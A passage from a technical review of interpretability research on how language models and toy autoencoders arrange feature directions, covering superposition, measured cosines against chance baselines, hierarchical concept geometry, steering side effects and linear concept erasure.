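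Linear probes can read all three features exactly from a plane here because canine always equals dog plus wolf. No set of linear probes could do this if the three values varied independently. For example, the readings would be wrong for a picture of a canine that was neither a dog nor a wolf.

Weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises the sum of the squared weights, favours this solution. The squared lengths of the representation vectors add up to the sum of the diagonal entries of P, which is d for a projection onto d components. In the example it is 3 × 2/3, or 2. If a network instead relies on the ReLU to filter out interference, each feature needs a squared length of about 1 to preserve its signal, so representing all m features requires a total of about m. With 10,000 features and 200 dimensions, the total is 200 for the projection and about 10,000 for the ReLU solution.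 The projection gives the average feature a squared length of 0.02, so nearly all of its reading has to come from other features.

Such a solution is accurate only if a few components account for most of the variation. In real text, the covariance is only approximately low-rank, and the error $\varepsilon_i$ can give absent features positive readings. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove many of these false positives, so correlated features can reinforce each other while the same network filters out harmful interference.

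### Twelve artificial months

Prieto and colleagues first tested this on 12 artificial features arranged like the months of a year. For each input, they picked a point in the year and switched each feature on or off at random. The probability of being on was highest for the month at that point and fell with distance around the circle. With their published settings, the probability is about 95% for that month, 62% for a month two months away and 0.1% for the month six months away.

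The purely linear network always projected the 12 features onto their leading components. The network with a ReLU did almost the same when it had fewer than six dimensions, arranging the months in the circular pattern of the data. With six to ten dimensions, it placed the features in opposite pairs instead. Six dimensions have room for exactly 12 features in opposite pairs, and a pair causes little error if its members seldom occur together. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own perpendicular direction, and no trace of the circle remained. Results were similar for data built around a figure of eight or a sphere, where the two networks arranged the features alike in two or three dimensions but differently in higher dimensions.

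Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2022 experiments to the data. In the correlated pairs that Elhage and colleagues used, every principal component carried a substantial share of the variance, so the data had no low-rank structure to exploit. For rarely active features, the two values in such a pair have a correlation of about 0.75. Their sum therefore carries seven-eighths of the pair's variance, and their difference carries the other eighth. Keeping only the sum makes the two features indistinguishable. In addition, the sums of three pairs are equally large, and a network with two dimensions can't keep all three.

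The artificial months are much more strongly correlated. Their two leading components account for about 65% of the variance of all 12 features, compared with 17% if the months were independent. A circular code loses some detail about individual months but records the time of year.

In both sets of results, correlated features become perpendicular once the network has enough dimensions. Features in these networks therefore overlap only when dimensions are scarce, and co-occurrence determines which ones do. The word vectors that Karkada and colleagues study overlap however many dimensions are available. This is because they are trained to reproduce how often words occur together, whereas an autoencoder is trained to recover which words are present.

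### Ten thousand words

Real words are correlated in much more complicated ways than pairs or circles. Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing very common words such as prepositions. Each input recorded only which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained another autoencoder with a ReLU on about 1.6 million of these inputs and validated it on 180,000.

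With 1,000 dimensions, the month vectors formed a circle in their two leading components, as the month words did in the data. "Christmas" and "summer" lay near the months they usually appear with. A text that mentioned "December" therefore raised the reading on "Christmas", but one that mentioned all 12 months hardly affected it, because vectors spread around a circle nearly cancel when added.

A linear decoder recovered the month words with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98, although no two month vectors were orthogonal. Overlap evidently did little harm, but the score is weaker evidence that the overlap helped, because a trained linear decoder can subtract overlaps, as dual probes do.

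Comparing words in isolation and in context gives more direct evidence that overlap helps. When the input was only "Beatles", the network's reading for the word was close to zero. On validation texts, however, its R² for "Beatles" was above 0.5, and in 81% of the texts that contained the word, the other words brought the reading closer to the correct value. "Christmas" on its own gave a reading of only about 0.2, and context again helped in 81% of cases. For "mbar", a unit of pressure, words such as "barometric" helped every time.

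A text can mention the band members without mentioning "Beatles", and the network uses a negative bias to avoid falsely detecting the word in such texts. That bias also lowers the reading when "Beatles" appears in an unusual context, so the network can miss it. The reading depends partly on the surrounding words, which improves average accuracy but makes the reading less useful to someone who wants to know whether "Beatles" itself appeared.

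Prieto and colleagues also counted how many words needed the ReLU. With 800 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5 on the recovery score, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, which they call linear superposition. Another 4,073 words were in non-linear superposition, reaching the threshold only with a non-linear decoder. Over half of the vocabulary apparently did not reach it with either decoder.

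These counts show that linear readouts were not enough for most of the words the network recovered. They don't measure how often interference was helpful. A frequent word might pass the linear test because it has a direction almost to itself, and a word that needs the ReLU, as "Beatles" probably does, can still benefit greatly from its context.

In a two-dimensional map of the whole vocabulary, word vectors from a network with 200 dimensions formed clear clusters of verbs, personal names and sports terms. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but strengthened again when training included weight decay, as the argument about squared weights predicts. Maps of this kind can exaggerate clusters, but two other mapping methods also produced them. The main results also held on OpenWebText, a second collection of web text, where the days of the week formed a circle.

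Words can cluster with related words even when the network represents them poorly. Words with an R² below 0.3 still lay among related words. With 200 dimensions, the science words even separated into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the network could only partly recover many of them. A rare word can be placed in the right region because it shares components with more common words, before the network can reliably tell them apart.

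Word frequency also affected how long a pattern lasted as the network widened. In narrow networks, the months and the first ten Roman numerals were both arranged in order. As width increased, the months became nearly perpendicular to one another, while the rarer numerals stayed in order. Longer inputs had the opposite effect to wider networks. When each input covered more text, fewer components explained 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the network's output.

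### Circles without correlation

Co-occurrence can't explain every orderly shape. Networks trained to add numbers that wrap around to zero after a maximum, as on a clock, arrange the numbers in circles even when no two numbers appear together more often than chance. To account for this, Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as whether a word is "cat". A value-coding feature is a quantity that a linear readout can estimate, such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle.

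One network was trained to add numbers modulo 113, and another to give the direction from one US city to another as one of eight compass points. The second network learned a vector for each of 1,000 cities. No pair of numbers or cities appeared more than once, which ruled out the kind of correlation found in text. Even so, linear probes trained on some of the city vectors predicted the coordinates of the other cities with an average R² of 0.98.

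Prieto and colleagues tested whether the networks used these quantities by keeping only the directions that encoded them and replacing everything else in the vectors, over 90% of the dimensions, with its average. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2% on the map task and from 100% to 94.0% on addition. When they removed those directions and kept the rest, accuracy fell to 22.4% on the map task and 3.1% on addition. Most of the information the networks needed was therefore in a few directions.

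In a map of cities, the features are the two coordinates, and each city is a pair of values. Two neighbouring cities can therefore have very similar vectors without the features overlapping. The two coordinates fit at right angles in a plane however many cities there are, so the map requires no superposition. For the same reason, a circle of numbers can consist of two perpendicular features, a sine and a cosine.

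Scaling also affects the two kinds of feature differently. Doubling a presence-coding feature means the property is more strongly present, whereas doubling a cosine gives the cosine of a different angle or a number that isn't the cosine of any angle.

Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two cases apart by comparing the shape with the data. If the shape matches which features are active together, superposition is a plausible explanation. If the features are uncorrelated, the shape more likely comes from values that the task requires. The test is harder to apply to language, where both causes can apply, and how to use it in such cases remains an open problem. Month words, for example, occur together in calendar order, but they also name positions in a year, which a model may need to work out dates.

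### Whether the same angles return

If the data determines the angles between related features, networks trained on the same kind of data from different random starting points should end up with similar angles. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this with small classifiers in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the network had to compress the input into fewer dimensions than there were classes, then pick the class with the most evidence.

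They used three kinds of data. In the first, all inputs were independent. In the second, inputs for different classes were linked in pairs that became active together. In the third, the classes were arranged around a circle, and neighbours were often active together, much like the artificial months. For each kind, they trained ten networks and compared all 45 pairs of networks. They measured similarity as the correlation between the two networks' lists of cosines, which had one cosine for every pair of classes. Rotating a network's vectors does not affect this measure.

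| Classes and dimensions | Independent | Linked in pairs | Linked in a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 in 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 in 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Linked pairs tended to become perpendicular, as in Elhage and colleagues' experiments, but this determined only a few of the angles. The circular pattern constrained every class, and the classes appeared in the same cyclic order each time.

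The low scores for independent data don't necessarily mean that the networks learned different shapes. If the classes are statistically alike, swapping any two gives an equally good solution. Without correlations to determine which class belongs at which corner, two networks could both learn a regular hexagon but place the classes differently, and still get a low score.

This partly meets Yao and colleagues' demand for evidence that angles stay stable across training runs. The angles are stable across small networks trained on strongly correlated data, but we can infer little about two independent features from the particular cosine between them.

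### What toy networks cannot show

Some of the shapes in these experiments may be peculiar to small networks. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition would probably generalise to real models but were much less certain about the geometry. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studies the same autoencoder with 10,000 independent and equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, some features got vectors of substantial length and others got vectors of almost zero length, even though all the features were statistically identical. Above a critical width, every feature was represented.

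Guo and colleagues' theory treats interference as random noise, with overlaps of the smallest average size the Welch bound permits. It closely predicted both the number of features represented and the error, without assuming any polytopes. In the notation used here, the critical width grows in proportion to k log(m/k), the same form as the compressed-sensing bound. Above that width, the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/d. So for large numbers of independent features, nearly random directions describe the arrangement better than triangles and pentagons do. But all the features were independent, so the result doesn't extend to correlated features such as "December" and "Christmas".

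The autoencoders also can't test one of the three views. They use the same matrix to write and to read, so they can't combine overlapping representation vectors with different, non-overlapping probes. This constraint also gives the angles a definite meaning, because in a linear network with separate matrices they could change without affecting the output. Prieto and colleagues list networks with separate matrices as future work. For now, the results only show how correlated features are arranged when every probe has to equal its representation vector, which need not be true in a language model.

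Another limitation is that an autoencoder is trained only to reproduce its input, whereas a language model computes new features from old ones and uses them to predict text. Prieto and colleagues used a setup somewhat closer to a language model, a two-layer transformer, which is the type of network language models use, and again found clusters and a circle of months. But they trained it to list the words that had appeared so far, which is still a test of memory. Neither kind of training rewards a network for applying what it has learned about dogs to wolves, so these experiments can't test Hinton and colleagues' argument that overlap helps a network generalise.

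## Whether language models are measured to keep features orthogonal

In a language model, unlike a toy network, researchers have to estimate each feature's direction, usually from lists of words, before they can measure the angles between features. Some studies have found cosines near zero and concluded that the model keeps those concepts apart. Others have found sizeable cosines between concepts that people also associate. Neither result means much until we compare it with the cosines between directions that have no meaning.

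### What chance predicts

The typical cosine between random directions, 1/√d, is 0.022 in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B and 0.016 in the 4,096 of LLaMA-2 7B. A cosine of 0.01 between the directions for gender and language may therefore be due to chance. Showing that training makes features more orthogonal would require a large set of cosines with a spread smaller than 1/√d. Large cosines are easier to interpret, since 0.2 is about nine times the typical size for random directions in Gemma 2B.

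That yardstick assumes that the vectors spread evenly over all d dimensions. Suppose instead that the variances along the principal components are $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$. For two vectors drawn at random from such a cloud, centred on zero, the typical size of the cosine is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_d^2}}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

With equal variances, the typical chance cosine is again 1/√d. If the variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, 4,096 dimensions behave like 48, and the typical chance cosine is 0.14. Uneven variances do occur in practice. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The variances of these directions follow a power law, with the steepest fall in the middle layers.

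A shared mean also inflates cosines. If every vector contains the same component, half as long as the part unique to that vector, every pair has a cosine of about 0.2 regardless of what the vectors represent. Guha's tolerance for the token vectors of Llama 2 is 0.0645, about twice the 0.031 that the same rule would give for random vectors. Meaning, an uneven spread and a shared mean could each explain the excess.

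Subtracting the mean removes the shared component. Taking differences such as "queen" minus "king" also removes it, but introduces another bias. "French" minus "English" and "German" minus "English" both contain the English vector, so their cosine is 0.5 even if the three original vectors are orthogonal and equally long.

Estimation errors make feature directions look closer to perpendicular than they are. Suppose a researcher estimates a feature's direction by averaging the differences between ten word pairs, and each difference has a cosine of 0.3 with the true direction. If the rest of each difference is independent noise, the average has a cosine of about 0.7 with the true direction, and the measured cosine between two features estimated this way is about half the true one.

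Whitening evens out the variances, which brings the chance level for cosines back to about 1/√d. It can also remove overlap that was in the model, so low cosines after whitening are weak evidence about how features are arranged in the model.

### Concepts that can vary freely

The first large claim for orthogonality was based on the causal inner product, under which two concepts that can vary independently should have perpendicular directions. Park and colleagues tested this in 2023 on the output token vectors of LLaMA-2 7B, using 27 concepts. Twenty-two came from a standard collection of word analogies, including verb forms, plurals, and countries and their capitals. Four were pairs of languages, and one contrasted common words with rarer synonyms, such as "bad" with "terrible".

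They first checked that each concept had a direction. For every word pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and projected the left-out pair onto it. The left-out pairs lined up with the direction much better than random word pairs did, for every concept except the part-whole relation.

Most of the 351 pairs of concepts were then nearly orthogonal. The exceptions formed blocks. The ten verb concepts overlapped with one another, and so did the four language pairs. Park and colleagues took the blocks as a sign that the inner product reflects meaning, but shared endpoints would produce much the same blocks. Five of the six combinations of their language pairs have a language in common, as English–French and French–German do, and several of the verb concepts start from the same base form. Even if the underlying vectors were unrelated, differences that share an endpoint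 would have cosines of about 0.5 in size.

The overlap between capitalisation and language is harder to explain that way. The direction from lower case to upper case overlapped with every language pair except French–Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest this is because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, whereas German capitalises all nouns and English only proper ones.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues note that semantically unrelated concepts are almost orthogonal in LLaMA-2 even without whitening, under the ordinary inner product. But random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost orthogonal too, so this could happen even if training did nothing to make the concepts orthogonal.

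In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the exceptions by testing languages. They used translated words to estimate a direction for each of the 28 pairs among four Germanic and four Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most pairs of directions with no language in common were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. They acknowledge that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce near-orthogonality by itself, and base their argument on the pairs that deviate, which tend to involve related languages.

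Marinov and colleagues' best evidence for meaningful overlap comes from running text. In Qwen3-4B, the Italian–Portuguese direction partly separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the male–female direction did not. A shared endpoint can't explain that result, because neither French nor Spanish was used to define the Italian–Portuguese direction. Some of the other deviations may be less informative, because they also found large values for languages that the model represents poorly, and their word pairs gave weaker directions for close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish.

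### From animal to mammal

Gender and language are an easy pair to treat as orthogonal because they are unrelated. Orthogonality is harder to claim when one concept entails the other. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, require that pushing a text towards "animal" leave the odds of a mammal word against a bird word unchanged. Every animal word's vector must then have the same inner product with the animal vector, since otherwise the push would favour some animals over others. The difference between any two animal words' vectors is therefore perpendicular to the animal vector. If each concept's vector has the right length, the mammal vector minus the animal vector is also perpendicular to the animal vector.

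They tested this on the output token vectors of Gemma 2B, after whitening, using 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet. Each category had at least 50 words in the model's 256,000-token vocabulary. They used linear discriminant analysis to find each category's vector, a direction along which the category's words have nearly equal values and are separated from other words.

Park and colleagues fitted these vectors to 70% of a category's words. The average reading was near 1 for the remaining 30% and near 0 for random words. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the readings for the held-out words also dropped to near 0, so the category directions depend on what the words mean. The cosine between a parent's vector and the step from it to its child's vector was close to 0 throughout the noun hierarchy. Results for LLaMA-3 8B were largely similar.

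The method makes this outcome more likely, because it looks for a direction along which animal words hardly differ, and such a direction is nearly perpendicular to the differences between them. Results also vary widely between individual words. Adding the direction from plant to animal raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06. But the standard deviation of the second change was 1.2, so the odds changed by a factor of three or more for many word pairs.

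Park and colleagues found that the vectors for related categories overlap, as dog, wolf and animal did in the earlier code that added a remainder to a shared part. The cosines between category vectors followed the distances in WordNet, with close relatives more alike. Only the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to "animal". In the shuffled control, sibling categories were nearly orthogonal. People sometimes cite this work as evidence that language models store related concepts orthogonally, which is nearly the opposite of the result.

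### The same pattern from nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that the results on hierarchies are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They reran the published code on two new sets of words. One grouped emotion words under headings such as joy and sadness, and the other had five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each. Both sets showed the same pattern of orthogonality as the original animal categories, and so did the animal categories when random numbers replaced the trained token vectors.

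The emotion test is weaker than the others. Golechha and colleagues expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but both are kinds of emotion, so Park and colleagues' theory predicts a shared component and perpendicular steps for them too. The results for nonsense categories and untrained vectors are more damaging, because meaning cannot explain them.

Their theoretical argument assumes a vocabulary no larger than the number of dimensions. Whitening can then make all the token vectors mutually perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy will satisfy the orthogonality relations. Suppose every token has a vector of length one, perpendicular to all the others, and a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. If the parent category has N words and the child consists of any n of them, the parent's vector has an inner product of 1/N both with itself and with the child's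 vector. The difference between the child's vector and the parent's is therefore exactly perpendicular to the parent's, even if the child's words were chosen at random.

Gemma 2B has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular to one another. Golechha and colleagues reply that random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the orthogonality relations still hold with errors of about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

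High-dimensional space alone does not make the step from parent to child orthogonal to the parent. If the two were unrelated random vectors of equal length, the step, which is the child minus the parent, would include the parent with a minus sign, and its cosine with the parent would be −0.71. Park and colleagues replaced each category's parent with a randomly chosen one as a control, and the cosines moved far from 0. The orthogonality is trivial because the child's words are a subset of the parent's, and a random parent removes both this subset relation and the relation in meaning.

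The conference version of the paper, dated February 2025, does not mention Golechha and colleagues, but it includes two further controls that bear on their objection. In the first, Park and colleagues kept the real hierarchy and shuffled the token vectors. The orthogonality remained, which confirms that the simple version of the result is not evidence about meaning. In the second, they estimated each category from a separately drawn random 70% of its words, so that the words used for "mammal" were no longer a subset of those used for "animal". The shuffled vectors then gave clearly negative cosines, around −0.2, while the cosines for the real vectors stayed close to 0.

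The averaging argument predicts about the figure of −0.2. If token vectors are perpendicular and a child category has between a quarter and half of its parent's words, independent samples of 70% give a cosine between −0.16 and −0.24. The real vectors don't produce this negative cosine because animal words share a common component, which almost any large sample of them recovers. The control that answers the objection is thus evidence of overlap among animal words. It also supports the claim that the step to a subcategory is roughly perpendicular to what they share, though the estimation method makes that result more likely.

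Park and colleagues also describe a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as the corners of a polytope, a solid with flat sides. This description adds little, since any four vectors in general position are the corners of a tetrahedron. Golechha and colleagues found the same shapes with nonsense categories. The same objection applies to the tetrahedron that Marinov and colleagues report for the four Germanic languages.

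### Orthogonality as a by-product of word counts

The shared component could come from word counts alone. Nava and Wyart applied the 70% test to the artificial vectors they had computed from co-occurrence. The step from parent to child was close to perpendicular to the parent, as in Gemma 2B, and a wrongly assigned parent gave a cosine far from 0. The step was not exactly perpendicular even in the artificial vectors, which contain no noise.

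The step from a higher concept to a lower one is nearly perpendicular to the higher concept's vector only when each concept's vector summarises all the words beneath it. For individual words, the curve that Nava and Wyart fitted gives a word and the word directly above it, such as "owl" and "bird", a cosine of only 0.29. If those two vectors are equally long, the step from "bird" to "owl" has a cosine of about −0.6 with "bird".

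Nava and Wyart found that broad branches separate before finer ones in Gemma's output vectors, both with and without whitening. So at least this part of the geometry does not come from the whitening step.

### Angles that follow human judgments

A stronger test of whether directions overlap where meanings do would be to predict the size of each overlap from a source outside the model. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) uses a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated words on scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. About 24 people rated each word on each scale. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that such ratings are correlated. For instance, people tend to rate soft things as kind. Three dimensions (roughly good against bad, strong against weak and active against passive) capture much of the variation.

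They built a direction for each of 28 scales from ten pairs of opposites, using the input embeddings of Google's Gemma 3 models. The positions of 301 words along these directions correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. In the 12-billion-parameter model, many of the 378 cosines between pairs of directions were below 0.05, but many others lay between 0.1 and 0.3. These cosines had a correlation of 0.76 with the correlations between the same scales in the survey.

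The correlation of 0.76 with the survey doesn't depend on getting the chance level right. If Gemma's token vectors are spread unevenly, as they may well be, cosines of 0.1 or 0.2 could arise at random, but random overlaps should not correlate with a survey. The 378 values are not independent, since they come from only 28 directions, but the correlation is still far too high to be an accident. Because each direction averages only ten word pairs, the true overlaps are probably larger than the measured ones.

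Whitening the vectors first, as Park and colleagues do, lowered the average correlation between word positions and human ratings by about 20%. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that mild overlap faithfully reflects meaning and that whitening distorts it. One possible reply is that human ratings mix concepts together, so an inner product designed to separate concepts should agree with them less. The lower correlation still indicates that the overlap whitening removes is related to what people think about words.

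Token vectors are only the first step in a model's processing, and researchers usually look for features in the middle layers. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore repeated the comparison on activations from two Llama models, taken 30% of the way through the smaller model and 50% of the way through the larger. They fed in four short prompts about each word, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations. The correlation between word positions and human ratings ranged from above 0.3 on the weakest of 32 scales to above 0.8 on the strongest. Two Qwen models also showed the match between the angles and the survey described earlier for the Llama models.

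The leading three-dimensional subspace in each model closely matched the one from the survey, which is stronger evidence than the large share of variation that three principal components captured. If a layer's variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on over the smaller model's 3,072 dimensions, its three leading components hold 21% of the variance, and a sample of only 32 random directions would appear even more concentrated.

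Psychologists chose many of the scales in these two studies because they cover how people judge things in general, and almost any adjective is at least slightly positive or negative. Two features picked at random from a language model, such as "is a surname" and "mentions rainfall", might overlap much less.

### Circles and clusters

Related features can also have a low cosine. If a model spaces the days of the week evenly around a circle, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, days two apart −0.22, and days three apart −0.90. The average over all pairs is only −0.17, although every pair is related.

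The days probably also share a component that separates them from other words. If that component is as long as the circular part, the three cosines become 0.81, 0.39 and 0.05. Monday and Thursday would then look almost orthogonal, though they are nearly opposite on the circle. Someone who checked only that pair would conclude that the model treats the two days as unrelated. Finding the circle requires first subtracting the average of the seven vectors.

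Larger sets of features have too many pairs to inspect individually, so researchers look at clusters instead. In dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn from language models, features that tend to be active on the same texts also have nearby directions. This pattern holds for coarse groups and is far stronger than in a random arrangement. For example, features for mathematics and code occupy a region of their own. This agrees with the word clusters in the autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, but here the directions come from a model trained to predict text. However, the sparse autoencoder's training determines which directions are in the dictionary, so it could contribute to the pattern.

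### What chance leaves unexplained

The measurements are more consistent with each other than the papers' main claims suggest. The table compares the measurement for each kind of pair with the value expected for directions that carry no meaning.

| Pair | Measured | Without meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Two contrasts that can vary freely, such as gender and language | near 0 | near 0 |
| Two contrasts with a common endpoint, such as English–French and French–German | clear overlap | about 0.5 in size |
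| A category and the step to its subcategory, from separate samples of words | near 0 | about −0.2 |
| Two categories with the same parent, such as mammal and bird | clear overlap | near 0 |
| Two scales on which people rate words | many between 0.1 and 0.3, in line with the survey | unrelated to the survey |

Chance fully explains the first two rows but not the other three, in each of which the model's vectors share components that correspond to something in the meaning of the words. None of these experiments shows that a language model places unrelated features closer to right angles than random placement would.

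Average overlap can't show whether a model keeps its features orthogonal either. Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions holds a million features in random directions, except that each has a cosine of 0.3 with 100 related features. These related pairs raise the average squared cosine by only about 4% above that of a random arrangement. A survey of randomly chosen pairs would almost certainly miss them, since only one pair in 10,000 is related. But if five of the features related to a given feature are active on the same input, each with value 1, they add 1.5 to its reading, which is more than the feature itself adds when it is present.

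## Whether orthogonal directions can be edited independently

Researchers also edit a model's representations directly, for instance to make its answers kinder or to remove information about a person's gender. Such an edit is useful only if it does not change unrelated features, and people often assume that orthogonal directions guarantee this.

### What an edit changes

Steering adds a multiple α of feature i's representation vector to the representation. Because a linear readout is an inner product, the reading of feature j changes by

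$$\alpha\,\langle b_j, a_i\rangle$$

This change depends on the angle between i's representation vector and j's probe, not on the angle between the two representation vectors. In the earlier example of "cat" and "happy", adding the cat vector leaves the reading of happy unchanged, although their representation vectors overlap. Dog and invoice may have perpendicular representation vectors, but adding dog's vector still raises the invoice reading by 0.3 if a later layer's probe for invoice has an inner product of 0.3 with that vector. Every side effect on a linear readout therefore appears in the table of inner products between probes and representation vectors, which Shi and colleagues write as $V^\top W$. The angles between representation vectors predict those side effects only if each feature's probe is its own representation vector.

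Editing one feature can also affect perpendicular features because later layers are not linear. Language models rescale the representation to a standard length before most of their computations. Adding a perpendicular vector 0.35 times as long as the representation makes the total about 6% longer, so the rescaling weakens every other reading by about 6%. Neurons also combine features. Suppose dog and leash are perpendicular, and a neuron computes ReLU(dog + leash − 1), which is positive only when a text mentions both. Adding dog's vector then activates the neuron only if the text mentions a leash. The active neuron adds another vector to the representation, and that vector can overlap with any feature. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that perpendicular directions in trained models can affect each other in later layers. It therefore calls two directions representationally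 independent only if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged.

### Steering one scale moves others

Kozlowski and colleagues measured side effects on the 28 scales whose angles matched the human survey. They asked Gemma 3 models whether a word such as "winter" goes more with "kind" or "cruel" and recorded the probabilities of the two answers. Then they moved the word's input vector by 35% of its length along a different scale, such as ugly–beautiful, rescaled it to its original length and asked again. For each scale, they averaged the results over ten pairs of opposites and both orders of each pair.

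Moving "winter" towards beautiful made the model more likely to call it kind. Across all pairs of scales, such side effects grew roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. For the most closely aligned scales, they averaged about 10 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model. The effects were smaller in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models but followed the same pattern.

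Kozlowski and Boutyline repeated the experiment in the middle layers of two Llama models. They changed the representation only at the positions of the word being rated, so the edit could influence the answer only through later layers. The cosine again predicted both the direction and the size of the side effects. The side effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 3-billion-parameter one, but so was the effect on the intended scale. They conclude that the larger model is harder to steer in general, and that its features are not necessarily more independent.

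If the models read "kind" with a probe perpendicular to the beautiful direction, steering towards beautiful would not have directly changed the answer, whatever the cosine between the kind and beautiful directions. The results therefore suggest that the models do not separate these scales with exact dual probes. But the side effects may be inferences rather than errors, since a person who came to see winter as more beautiful might also call it kinder. Because the cosines match the survey, both explanations, interference and inference, predict much the same pattern. Distinguishing them would require pairs of scales whose directions overlap much more, or much less, than people's ratings do.

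### The price of a perpendicular edit

One way to avoid side effects is to remove the shared part from the steering vector. If u and v are unit vectors with cosine ρ, and the aim is to steer along u without affecting v, the edited vector is u − ρv, the numerator of the earlier formula for a dual probe. It has no effect along v and keeps only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original effect along u. The table shows this reduction for a target read along its own direction.

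| Cosine | Length left | Effect left on the target | Length needed for the full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.67 |
| 0.87 (dog and wolf, 30 degrees apart) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

At the cosines of 0.1 to 0.3 that Kozlowski and colleagues found between many scales, a perpendicular edit loses less than a tenth of its effect. At 0.8, it loses nearly two-thirds. Multiplying the remaining vector by 2.8 restores the full effect, but also multiplies the edit's effect on any other feature it overlaps. Edits also can't be arbitrarily strong. Both steering studies added vectors about a third as long as the representation because that strength kept the output coherent. If the perpendicular edit has to be the same length as the original, it has 60% of the original's effect at a cosine of 0.8.

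Steering adds the same vector to every input. To delete a feature wherever it occurs, researchers instead apply a linear map P to each representation. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) derives a lower bound on how much P must stretch some vectors if it deletes v and leaves u intact, so that Pv = 0 and Pu = u. Such a map turns u − ρv, which has length √(1 − ρ²), into u, which has length 1. Its largest stretching factor is therefore at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), the same factor by which a dual probe magnifies noise.

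A map that never stretches a vector cannot delete a direction v without also changing a direction u that overlaps with it. If their cosine is 0.8, the general inequality in *Hidden not Deleted* implies that deleting v completely changes u by at least 0.4 of u's length. If the map leaves u intact, at least half of v's length remains.

Whether the loss is acceptable depends on why the directions overlap. Suppose "nurse" overlaps with "female" because most nurses in the training text are women. A nurse need not be a woman, so someone who wants a model to treat job applicants equally can remove the shared part without damaging the concept of a nurse. Removing "animal" from "dog" does damage the concept, because every dog is an animal. In the code that built dog from the animal vector and a perpendicular remainder, the removal leaves only the remainder, and steering with it pushes a text towards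 dog without pushing it towards animal.

The cosine cannot distinguish these cases, because "nurse" and "female" could overlap as much as "dog" and "animal". Someone has to judge whether one concept can occur without the other. This is harder for "beautiful" and "kind", since neither entails the other but the two are usually associated. Whitening also reduces side effects, as Kozlowski and colleagues accept, but someone still has to make this judgement.

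### Erasing a concept

Research on concept erasure aims to edit representations so that no linear classifier can recover the concept, a stricter goal than deleting one direction. An early method, INLP, trains a classifier, projects out the direction it uses, and repeats. LEACE, published in 2023, achieves the goal of erasure while changing the representations as little as possible. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes LEACE's condition as zero covariance between the edited representation and the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this means that inputs with and without it must have the same average representation.

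Editing a representation so that no linear classifier can predict one feature can damage a related feature, even when their directions are perpendicular. Suppose "December" and "Christmas" have perpendicular vectors of length one, and their values have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6. The covariance of the representation with December's value is then proportional to December's vector plus 0.6 times Christmas's vector. A linear map that erases December must send that combination to zero. If these are the only two features, only Christmas's value minus 0.6 times December's remains, which accounts for 64% of the variance in Christmas. No linear map could avoid this loss, because if Christmas could still be recovered perfectly, a classifier could use it to predict December better than chance.

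*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) notes that earlier attempts to protect other information gave up the guarantee against linear classifiers. Its method, SPLINCE, keeps the guarantee and also preserves the representation's covariance with a chosen task. If the task is to detect Christmas, the two covariance vectors in the example have a cosine of 0.88, so the map must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 2.1. This preserves the covariance with Christmas but does not restore the missing 36% of its variance.

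*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) points out that non-linear predictors can recover a concept even after perfect linear erasure, and calls preventing this largely an open problem. For example, suppose a reading is 0 in texts without the concept, and 1 or −1 equally often in texts with it. The average is 0 in both groups, but the square of the reading is 0 without the concept and 1 with it. Later layers of a network can compute such functions, so linear erasure does not ensure that the network stops using the concept.

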